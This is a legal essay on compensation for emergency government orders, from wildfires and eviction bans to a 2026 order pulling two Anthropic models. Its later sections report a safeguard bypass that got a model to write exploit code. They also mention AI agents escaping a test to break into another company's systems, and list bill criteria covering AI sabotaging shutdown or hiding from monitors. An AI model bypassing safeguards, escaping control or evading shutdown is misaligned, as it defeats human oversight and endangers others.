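An owner can lose before the court considers necessity. Two ranches in Montana sought $8.8 million after firefighters burned their pasture and timber to contain a wildfire in 2017. In *McDonough Family Land, LP v. United States*, Judge Kaplan (2025) ruled against them after a four-day trial because they had not proved that the government caused their loss.

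The ranches had to show that their land would have fared better if the government had done nothing, with no deliberate burning but also no control lines or helicopter water drops. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, in *Court Addresses Government Liability for Federal Wildfire Suppression Efforts* (2025), their expert had considered only whether the burning was a "substantial factor" in the damage, which is not the legal test. The evidence suggested that the wildfire would have done at least as much damage by itself.

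This baseline resembles the one that defeated AIG's shareholders, and it is open to a similar objection. If the water drops alone would have saved a ranch, then the deliberate burning caused the owner's loss, even though the ranch would also have burned with no firefighters there.

Courts will have more chances to settle these questions. Shapiro reports that plaintiffs are seeking billions of dollars in pending claims over federal firefighting, and a New Mexico county is seeking more than $1.6 billion of that.

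### The house in McKinney

On July 25, 2020, an armed fugitive took refuge in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, with a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped. Baker had moved to Montana. Her daughter, who was preparing the house for sale, got out and raised the alarm. The man released the girl but told police he would shoot it out with them. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the doors and flattened the fence with an armoured vehicle. When they got inside, they found that he had killed himself.

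The damage came to about $50,000. The city and Baker's insurer both refused to pay. Justice Sotomayor noted in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024) that home insurance generally excludes damage by public authorities. Baker sued, and the city offered to pay her losses in full, but she wanted it to change its policy for other people in her position. In 2022 a jury awarded her $59,656.59.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the award. Judge Higginson (2023), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, rejected the city's argument that the police power completely exempted it from paying compensation. But he held that the Takings Clause requires no compensation when officials must damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker had agreed throughout that the destruction was necessary, so the court did not examine whether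 it was. An owner who concedes that officials had no alternative may therefore lose the claim.

Higginson relied mainly on history. In a 1788 Pennsylvania case, the judges denied compensation for 227 barrels of flour that officials had moved to a depot, where the British captured them. The judges recalled that during the Great Fire of 1666, the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down because he feared being sued for trespass, and half the city burned. In 1822 a congressional committee rejected a Louisiana landowner's claim for $19,250. American militia had cut a levee and flooded his land to stop the British from bringing cannon to New Orleans.

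This shows that the exception is old, but it doesn't show that the exception is fair. Higginson himself observed that scholars who accept the history tend to think the rule is unfair to people like Baker. The history is also disputed. *Take in Case of Emergency* argues that the original meaning of the Fifth Amendment supports no general exception for necessity.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2024. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately that the case raised a serious question. She read *Bowditch* and *Caltex* as cases about property that would have been destroyed anyway, whereas destroying Baker's house was "necessary, but not inevitable". Her statement is not a ruling, but the distinction is good, because an owner whose building is about to burn loses little when firefighters pull it down, while Baker would probably still have had an intact house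 if the fugitive had surrendered.

Baker then asked the trial court to enter judgment under the Texas Constitution, which requires compensation when the government has "taken, damaged, or destroyed" property for public use. The court agreed, and on May 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the full award in *Baker v. City of McKinney*. The Fifth Circuit followed a 1980 Texas Supreme Court decision about a house that police had burned to drive out escaped convicts. The Texas court had held that innocent third parties were entitled to payment, without saying that the officers had acted wrongly.

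The 2026 decision rests on Texas law, and the judges did not publish it as a precedent. It leaves the federal exception in place and does not support claims against the federal government.

### The German distinction between causer and bystander

Under German law, compensation depends partly on who was responsible for the danger, which American courts often don't consider. Each German state has its own police law, but the main rules are similar. Officials must normally act first against the person whose conduct caused the danger or who owns or controls the dangerous thing. That person must remove the danger at her own expense, even if she was not at fault, and generally gets no compensation.

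Officials can use a bystander's property only if the danger is serious and imminent and they cannot stop it in time by acting against those responsible or using their own resources. The state must then compensate the bystander, and it can try to recover the money from whoever caused the danger.

A landlord whose flat is damaged when police lawfully search a tenant's home can have a claim too, under a separate rule about people who make a special sacrifice for the public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that the landlord loses this right if he let the flat, or allowed the tenancy to continue, when he knew or should obviously have realised that the tenant was using it for crime. On that approach, Baker would have had a strong claim. The brewer in *Mugler* would have had no such right, and neither would an AI developer whose own model created the danger.

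Responsibility for the danger is a better guide than immediacy to who should bear a loss. An urgent threat can justify breaking down Baker's door, but it doesn't make her responsible for the man inside. But responsibility can be hard to assign. German law would probably treat the Virginia cedars as the source of the danger, although the disease depended just as much on the apple trees.

Treating every owner of a dangerous thing as if they had caused the danger can also be harsh. In 2000 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of landowners who had to clean up pollution they had neither caused nor known about. It held that authorities generally could not make such an owner pay more than the land would be worth after the clean-up.

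Harmless businesses do not always receive compensation either. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by the owner of a hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg that had closed during the pandemic, although nobody there had been infected. The court held that the infection-control statute set out who could claim and did not include businesses that closed under general orders. It left the legislature to decide on help for whole industries.

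### What if there was no danger?

Officials sometimes act on a reasonable suspicion that proves wrong. In *Miller v. Horton*, decided by the Massachusetts high court in 1891, a town health board had killed a horse on the order of state commissioners, who had declared that it had glanders, a contagious disease. The trial judge found that it did not. Justice Holmes wrote for a divided court that the order did not protect the men who had carried it out from liability, because the statute let officials kill an animal without paying only if it was in fact infected.

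The Illinois Supreme Court reached the same conclusion that year in *Pearson v. Zehr*. The officials said they had investigated honestly and carefully before deciding that the horses had glanders or had been exposed to it. The state's law provided no compensation for animals killed by mistake, and the court held that an honest investigation was no defence if the horses were healthy.

These rulings follow from the argument about dangerous uses. If an owner goes unpaid because she had no right to keep a dangerous animal, that reason doesn't apply if the animal was safe. The necessity doctrine treats mistakes differently. Under Bush's test, officials who reasonably believe a fire is about to spread can rely on what they knew at the time, even if the wind then drops and the fire goes out.

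In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food that inspectors considered rotten without first holding a hearing, partly because the owner could sue the officials afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound. Making officials pay personally for reasonable mistakes is hard on them, and later law has given them much more protection. But it has not consistently given owners a claim against the government instead.

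During a salmonella outbreak in 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration warned consumers not to eat certain tomatoes, and sales collapsed. Investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to peppers. Tomato growers and packers claimed a taking, but the Federal Circuit ruled against them in 2015 because the agency had only issued a warning and had not ordered anyone to stop selling. A South Carolina farm that put its losses at about $15 million sued for negligence instead. It lost in 2016 because the decision to warn the public was discretionary. A firm under a formal halt order could show that it had been ordered to stop, but a negligence claim would still face the objection that the government's decision was discretionary.

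German courts treat the lawfulness of an official's act and who bears the loss as separate questions. Officials may act against someone who reasonably appears to be responsible for a danger, and their action remains lawful even if the danger turns out not to exist. Since 1992, however, the Federal Court of Justice has treated that person as a bystander entitled to compensation, unless she was to blame for the suspicion. This is fairer than either American approach because neither the official nor the owner pays for a reasonable mistake. A firm that had misled officials about its safety tests would be to blame for their suspicion and could not claim compensation.

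## What if the order was itself unlawful?

An owner who proves that officials had no authority to issue an emergency order may defeat her own claim for compensation, because American takings law requires payment only for acts that officials were authorized to carry out. In 2024 the Federal Circuit sided with a group of landlords and relaxed this rule for officials who exceed their powers in good faith. The landlords were still negotiating for money in 2026.

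### Why an illegal act may not count as a taking

Wheeler applied the strict version of the rule in the AIG case. He decided that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the company's shares, so he held that Starr's takings claim "necessarily must fail".

The rule exists because Congress controls public spending. If officials could seize property without Congress's permission and leave the Treasury to pay, they could spend money Congress had never approved. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1910, a federal agency had rented all of a building except the basement for $4,000 a year, but used the basement anyway. The owners asked for $6,000. Congress appropriated $4,500 and specified that this was full compensation. The Court refused to award the owners more, because the officials could not commit the government to a sum Congress had declined to pay. In 1920 the Court held that the government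 owed nothing for an army general's seizure of land before the Secretary of War approved it, because Congress had authorized only the Secretary to take land.

The strict rule protects Congress at the owner's expense. Losing property to an official who has no right to take it is at least as bad as losing it in a lawful taking, yet the Treasury must pay for the lawful taking and may owe nothing for the other. The government can therefore defend itself by arguing that its own order was illegal.

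### What an illegal exaction claim can recover

An illegal exaction claim is supposed to cover unauthorised acts, but it returns only what the government obtained. Courts have stretched that limit a little. In 1996 the Federal Circuit allowed a claim by airlines after immigration officials had forced them to pay for housing asylum seekers. The airlines had paid other people, but the expense was the government's.

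Suppose an unlawful halt order costs a developer $50 million in sales and makes it pay the agency $1 million for inspections. The developer could use an exaction claim to recover the $1 million, but not the $50 million, because the government never received that money.

Import tariffs are a much better fit for a refund. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, did not authorise the president to impose them. Importers had paid well over $100 billion, and the customs service had records of what each had paid. They sought refunds through the customs system and the Court of International Trade, which handles tariff disputes, and did not have to show that the tariffs had taken their property. The refunds covered only the duties, so a retailer that lost customers because the tariffs had raised its prices could not recover its lost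 profit this way.

### The landlords' case

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed a federal eviction ban, relying on a statute that lets it make regulations to prevent disease from spreading between states. Congress extended the ban by a month, and the CDC then extended it several more times. The ban ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court concluded that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers.

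The government had spent months defending the ban as lawful, but when landlords sued for compensation, it argued that the ban had been unauthorised and therefore could not be a taking. The Court of Federal Claims agreed and dismissed the case in 2022. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

Judge Prost, who had also written the AIG appeal decision, assumed for the sake of argument that the CDC had exceeded its statutory powers. But she held that such an act can still be "authorised" in takings law if it is "chargeable to the government", much as an employer can be liable for an employee who breaks the rules while doing her job. An act normally meets this test if officials carried it out in good faith, within the general scope of their duties, to implement a law Congress had passed, but not if Congress had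 explicitly prohibited it or otherwise clearly shown that it intended to prevent it.

She relied partly on a 1965 case about a gunnery range. After the government's lease on private land ended, military personnel dropped shells and fuel tanks on or near the land and threatened to arrest the caretakers. The court in that case held that they had acted within the general scope of their duties, even if they had been mistaken or acted wrongfully.

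By this test, the CDC's ban was authorised. Preventing the spread of disease between states was the agency's job, and the president had told it to consider halting evictions. Three Supreme Court justices and several other judges had found the agency's reading of the statute persuasive. Congress had not forbidden the ban and had extended it. Congress had also provided more than $46 billion in rental assistance, which was ultimately intended for landlords, so Prost saw little danger that officials were spending money without its approval.

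She also pointed out that, under the government's argument, officials could occupy someone's property, resist the owner's lawsuits for months and, when they lost, refuse to pay because the occupation had been unlawful.

### The dissent

Judge Timothy Dyk thought that officials act without authority whenever they exceed the statute that gives them their power. In his view, an act can be unlawful and still be authorised, but only if the officials made some other kind of error, such as misjudging the facts or breaking a different law. The two opinions therefore disagree about only one of these situations:

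| What officials did | Majority: can there be a takings claim? | Dissent: can there be a takings claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Used a power they had, but misjudged the facts | Yes | Yes |
| Exceeded the statute that empowered them, in good faith | Yes | No |
| Ignored an explicit ban in that statute | No | No |

Dyk objected that no Supreme Court decision had applied the majority's test. In the 1910 rent case, the Court had said that a taking is not the government's act unless Congress authorised it "expressly or by necessary implication". He also thought the ban failed even the majority's test, because the CDC had never done anything like it in the statute's 76 years. He warned that agencies would abandon legitimate programmes for fear of having to pay compensation.

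Dyk reads the 1910 opinion more naturally, though Prost could reply that Congress had set an express limit in that case. The majority has the better answer on who should bear the loss. Officials do the same harm whether they misread their statute or the evidence, and either way they are trying to do the job Congress gave them.

But the majority's test also has an odd result. If Congress has expressly forbidden an order, the owner loses the takings claim and may get nothing for the time the order was in force. Prost expected courts to stop such an order fairly quickly, but that helps little if the order lasts only eighteen days, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic did. The legal basis for that directive was also in doubt. If a court accepted Legion LegalTech's argument about informational materials and found that Congress had explicitly prohibited such restrictions, that finding would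 be a good reason to lift the directive but would weaken a later takings claim.

*Darby* also casts doubt on how Wheeler disposed of Starr's takings claim. If New York Fed officials believed in good faith that they could demand shares, their demand could have been authorised for takings purposes even though it exceeded the lending statute. The outside lawyer's "thin ice" email would then have been evidence of whether they held that belief in good faith. Starr would still have had to address AIG's consent to the deal and the question of who owned the claim.

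### What has happened since *Darby*

On June 6, 2025, the Federal Circuit denied the government's request to rehear the case, the law firm Jenner & Block reported in *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*. Judge Raymond Chen agreed with the majority but called the dissent's interpretation reasonable. In a passage quoted by the property news service Bisnow, he wrote that only the Supreme Court could clarify what "authorized" means.

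The Supreme Court has not done so. In September 2025 the Solicitor General asked for more time, until November 3, to seek its review (*Application for a Further Extension of Time*, 2025). The National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade body, later announced that the government had given up (*DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). By May 2026 more than 1,500 owners had joined the suit and were discussing a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the Associated Press (*Landlords want to be paid for pandemic losses*, 2026). They hoped for as much as $1.5 billion, a small fraction of the $57 billion that, according to the lawsuit, the ban and the backlog of evictions cost owners nationally.

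*Darby* remains binding on the Court of Federal Claims, but it answers only the objection that the order was unauthorised. Claimants must still show that the government took something, and the landlords in *Darby* relied entirely on their right to remove people from their buildings. Other courts have been less receptive to that argument. In August 2026 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit over eviction bans imposed by Washington State and some of its cities, saying that rules on landlords and tenants are generally not physical takings (Riley, 2026, *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*). A firm ordered to switch off a product has no unwanted occupant to remove, so it would find *Darby* most useful on the question of authority.

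### What an owner gains when a court sets an order aside

Dyk also argued that landlords had a remedy, because they could have asked a court to stop the ban. The landlords in *Darby* never did so, but waited nearly a year and then sued for money.

Other landlords sued to end the ban, and their experience weakens his argument. A district court in Washington vacated the CDC's order in May 2021, but the judge granted the government's request to suspend her ruling during its appeal. Although the landlords were right about the law, they remained subject to the ban until the Supreme Court lifted the suspension on August 26.

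Even if the firms had won quickly, they would not have been compensated for the months before the ruling. The Administrative Procedure Act waives the government's immunity only for relief "other than money damages", so a court that sets an order aside under the Act cannot also award damages for lost business.

The lack of compensation can at least help an owner get an injunction, because courts traditionally refuse one if money would be an adequate remedy. When President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court had to consider whether the steel companies could claim compensation afterwards. It noted that earlier decisions, including the 1910 rent case, cast doubt on compensation for unlawful seizures, and that the damages would be hard to measure. It then ruled the seizure unconstitutional and upheld the injunction. *Darby* makes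 later compensation more likely, which could give the government a new argument against an injunction.

### Germany's reactor shutdown

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident, German state authorities ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. They were carrying out a policy the federal government had announced.

The energy company RWE challenged the order for its plant at Biblis, in the state of Hesse. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because the state's environment ministry had not given RWE a hearing before issuing it, had misapplied the conditions in the nuclear statute, and had not properly exercised its discretion. In December Germany's Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. The Hesse ruling did not award RWE any money.

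E.ON, another energy company, had obeyed its shutdown orders without challenging them. It later sued for about €380 million in damages. A court in Hanover rejected the claim in July 2016, holding that E.ON could have sued in 2011 and kept its reactors running. German law generally denies damages to anyone who could have prevented the loss by going to court and deliberately or carelessly failed to do so. A suit against an official order normally suspends the order automatically, unless officials have directed that it take effect at once.

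This is close to Dyk's view that owners should try to stop an unlawful order before they ask for money. But the rule is fairer in Germany, where suing normally stops the order. An American firm that sues must usually keep obeying until a judge decides otherwise, and the landlords had to keep obeying even after they won. It would be harsh to deny owners compensation for not suing when suing did not work for the landlords who tried it.

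The German rule has a drawback too, because it penalises a company that obeys an order without challenging it in court because it wants to stay on good terms with the government. A firm in E.ON's position has to sue within weeks, while the public is still frightened, or risk losing its claim.

The reactors never restarted. In the summer of 2011 the German parliament passed a law that closed them permanently and set closing dates for the rest. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law, but required compensation for some wasted investments and for electricity that certain companies had been entitled to produce and no longer could. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. E.ON, which had failed to win damages for the earlier shutdown, shared in this compensation even though the law was largely valid.

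### The Credit Suisse bonds

On March 19, 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy its failing rival Credit Suisse. The same day, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off CHF 16.5 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a risky type of bond designed to absorb losses in a crisis. The bondholders were left with nothing, while shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received about CHF 3 billion in UBS shares.

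About 3,600 investors challenged the order. In October 2025 they won a test case, announced in the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). The court found that the event allowing a write-off under the bonds' terms had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. FINMA therefore needed other authority to cancel the debt. Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) quotes a passage describing the clause of Swiss banking law that FINMA had relied on as "too vague" for a write-off of other people's rights. The government's emergency ordinance could not provide the authority either.

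The court revoked FINMA's order in a partial decision. It has not yet ruled on restitution or compensation, as the law firm Borel & Barbey explained in *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court Has Annulled FINMA's Decision On Credit Suisse* (2025).

Setting aside an order could do more for these investors than for the owner of a halted reactor, because a court can in principle restore the debt FINMA cancelled but cannot restore three months of lost electricity production. Credit Suisse owed that debt, and UBS has since absorbed Credit Suisse, so UBS has a strong reason to resist the ruling. Bondholders might instead seek damages from the Swiss state, but that would be a separate claim.

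FINMA (2025) announced at once that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS appealed too. According to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, the Supreme Court suspended the lower court's ruling in the meantime, so the bonds are still worthless. The Federal Administrative Court put all the other bondholders' cases on hold until the Supreme Court decides (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let three investors see confidential discussions between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026).

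The appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). By then the Supreme Court had overturned another of the lower court's rulings on the rescue. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, it held that the finance ministry could cancel or cut bonuses for Credit Suisse staff, and that the lower court had interpreted the case too narrowly. This is only a weak sign that the bondholders will lose, because the bonus ruling rested on the public interest in limiting bankers' pay when taxpayers support a bank, whereas FINMA has to show that it could cancel a debt owed to outside investors.

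One group of investors sued Switzerland in New York for about $370 million. In July 2026 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and so had sovereign immunity, as SRF reported in *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*. Japanese investors have instead brought an arbitration claim under an investment treaty, which lets foreign investors seek money from a state without going through its courts.

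## What happened when the US government ordered AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two AI models from foreign nationals. The company took both off the market for nearly three weeks, until the two sides negotiated an end to the order. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the losses, and Anthropic does not appear to have asked for compensation.

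### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which the company rated as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. The public got Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each request and diverted those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

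The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American customers, to whom the order did not apply. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

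The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In return for the lifting of the order, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, Lutnick wrote, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to new models, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and set aside "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power, for government testing and research. Some of this continued work it was already doing, so it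 is hard to tell how much it conceded to get the order lifted. Any concessions are losses from the order, in addition to any lost sales.

### How dangerous was Fable 5?

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

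David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's version of events, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

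Anthropic replied that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. On June 12 it said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But by then the company had given other models the same task, and all of them, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write an equivalent demonstration.

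That comparison is the best public evidence about the danger, and it favours Anthropic. But it comes from Anthropic, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, not what a determined attacker might have done next with the same trick. The government published no technical findings that could be used to check Sacks's description. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after its June changes. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to stop the model.

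The repair that officials had asked for was feasible, which helps the government. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Some observers suspected another motive. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Defense Department because the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These circumstances make the order look less like a neutral response to risk, but they do not show that the officials who issued it acted in bad faith.

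### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send such a letter without public consultation, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad. Formally, the letter only required Anthropic to have a licence, but without one the effect was the same as an outright ban.

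Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by customers from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order points out that the restrictions nonetheless covered citizens of every foreign country, except lawful US residents, and that Commerce had not said what military-intelligence use it feared. The department also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits a new AI model better, but the department still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

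Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The rule applies readily to model weights, because a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights has received the technology itself.

Ordinary users receive neither the weights nor the source code. In a 2016 rule, the department had said that potential access to technology does not count as a release of it. It had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

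Commerce could argue that a model's answers let rivals copy it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code anyway. The comparison is good, though it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code.

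Rozenshtein suggests a different theory the government could use. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer containing that kind of information might itself be a controlled export, and the user has clearly received it. But this theory would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Commerce restricted every use of the models, including harmless ones such as drafting a letter. To defend a blanket restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

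In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that members thought existing law did not cover such use, although one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

The department therefore had a reasonable case for keeping the weights from foreign employees but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, expresses more doubt.

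### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI held back its new GPT-5.6 in late June because the government asked it to. It at first limited the model to a small group of trusted partners and said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model to the public by July 9.

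No law required the delay. Perez traces it to voluntary testing agreements from 2024. A presidential order on AI security, signed on June 2, gave officials no power to stop a release, and its section on frontier models says explicitly that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic receive its order after, by Sacks's account, turning down a similar request. OpenAI therefore has some basis for saying it acted under pressure, though its agreement would still be an obstacle to a takings claim.

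### Who bore the losses?

Anthropic lost whatever it would have earned from Fable 5 between June 12 and July 1. NDTV Profit called the shutdown "commercially costly" but gave no figure, and there seems to be no reliable estimate.

Anthropic's losses would be hard to estimate well. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so there was hardly any sales record to project from. Some customers must have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 and kept paying Anthropic. Subscriptions cover several models, so Anthropic lost no fees from subscribers who kept their plans. An accountant would have to subtract this continuing revenue and the savings on computing power from the projected revenue, then add the revenue lost from any customers who left for good.

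When the order came, Anthropic had recently submitted paperwork for a public share offering, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove observes that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models at will could have complicated the offering. There is no evidence that investors lowered their valuation of the company, but if they did, shareholders might have lost more than the company lost in sales.

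The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. The order, which was issued for safety reasons, also interrupted some safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them.

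### Legion's lawsuit

The only customer known to have sued was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software developers include Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

Legion sued on June 23. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI cannot catch up, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The passages that reporters quoted included no dollar figure for the harm. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was suing over the precedent, since the government could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

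Legion wanted the order lifted, and neither news report mentions a claim for money. Legion's argument that remote access is not a release was stronger than its argument about informational materials, because the statutory protection for such materials limits the president's emergency economic powers, and Commerce had relied on a different statute.

No judge decided either point. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had dropped its claims soon after Commerce lifted the controls. Neither the government nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a ruling to rely on.

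### Why hasn't Anthropic claimed compensation?

Anthropic has until June 2032 to bring a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, but it has given no public sign that it will. While the models were offline, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic sells to federal agencies, and a dispute with the government could have disrupted its share offering.

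Anthropic is willing to sue the government when it thinks the stakes are high enough. It challenged the Defense Department for labeling it a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the department in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither decision concerned the June order. Anthropic may have judged that eighteen days of lost sales did not justify another lawsuit, or that it would lose, but it has not said which.

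### Two bills in Congress

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They complained in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that Commerce had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. They also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face.

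The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
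- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escaped control, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

Incidents during structured testing would not count, so the June order would probably not have met the bill's standard. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but their work looks like structured testing, and nobody had reported any damage. The sponsors present their bill as a remedy for the June episode, yet it would give officials no clear power to act on a vulnerability before someone exploits it.

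A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and the system's operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

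Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm had occurred, on finding an imminent risk that a model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The bill's definition of risk leaves out information that people can readily find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model, so Anthropic's main defence in June might not have helped it.

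| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop training | Not stated | Yes, as part of "development" |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days, renewable |
| Review by the department | Request within 48 hours, answer within five days | Request for a hearing within 10 days, decision within 30 |
| Review by a court | Appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | Trial court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
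| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Compensation for the developer | None | None |

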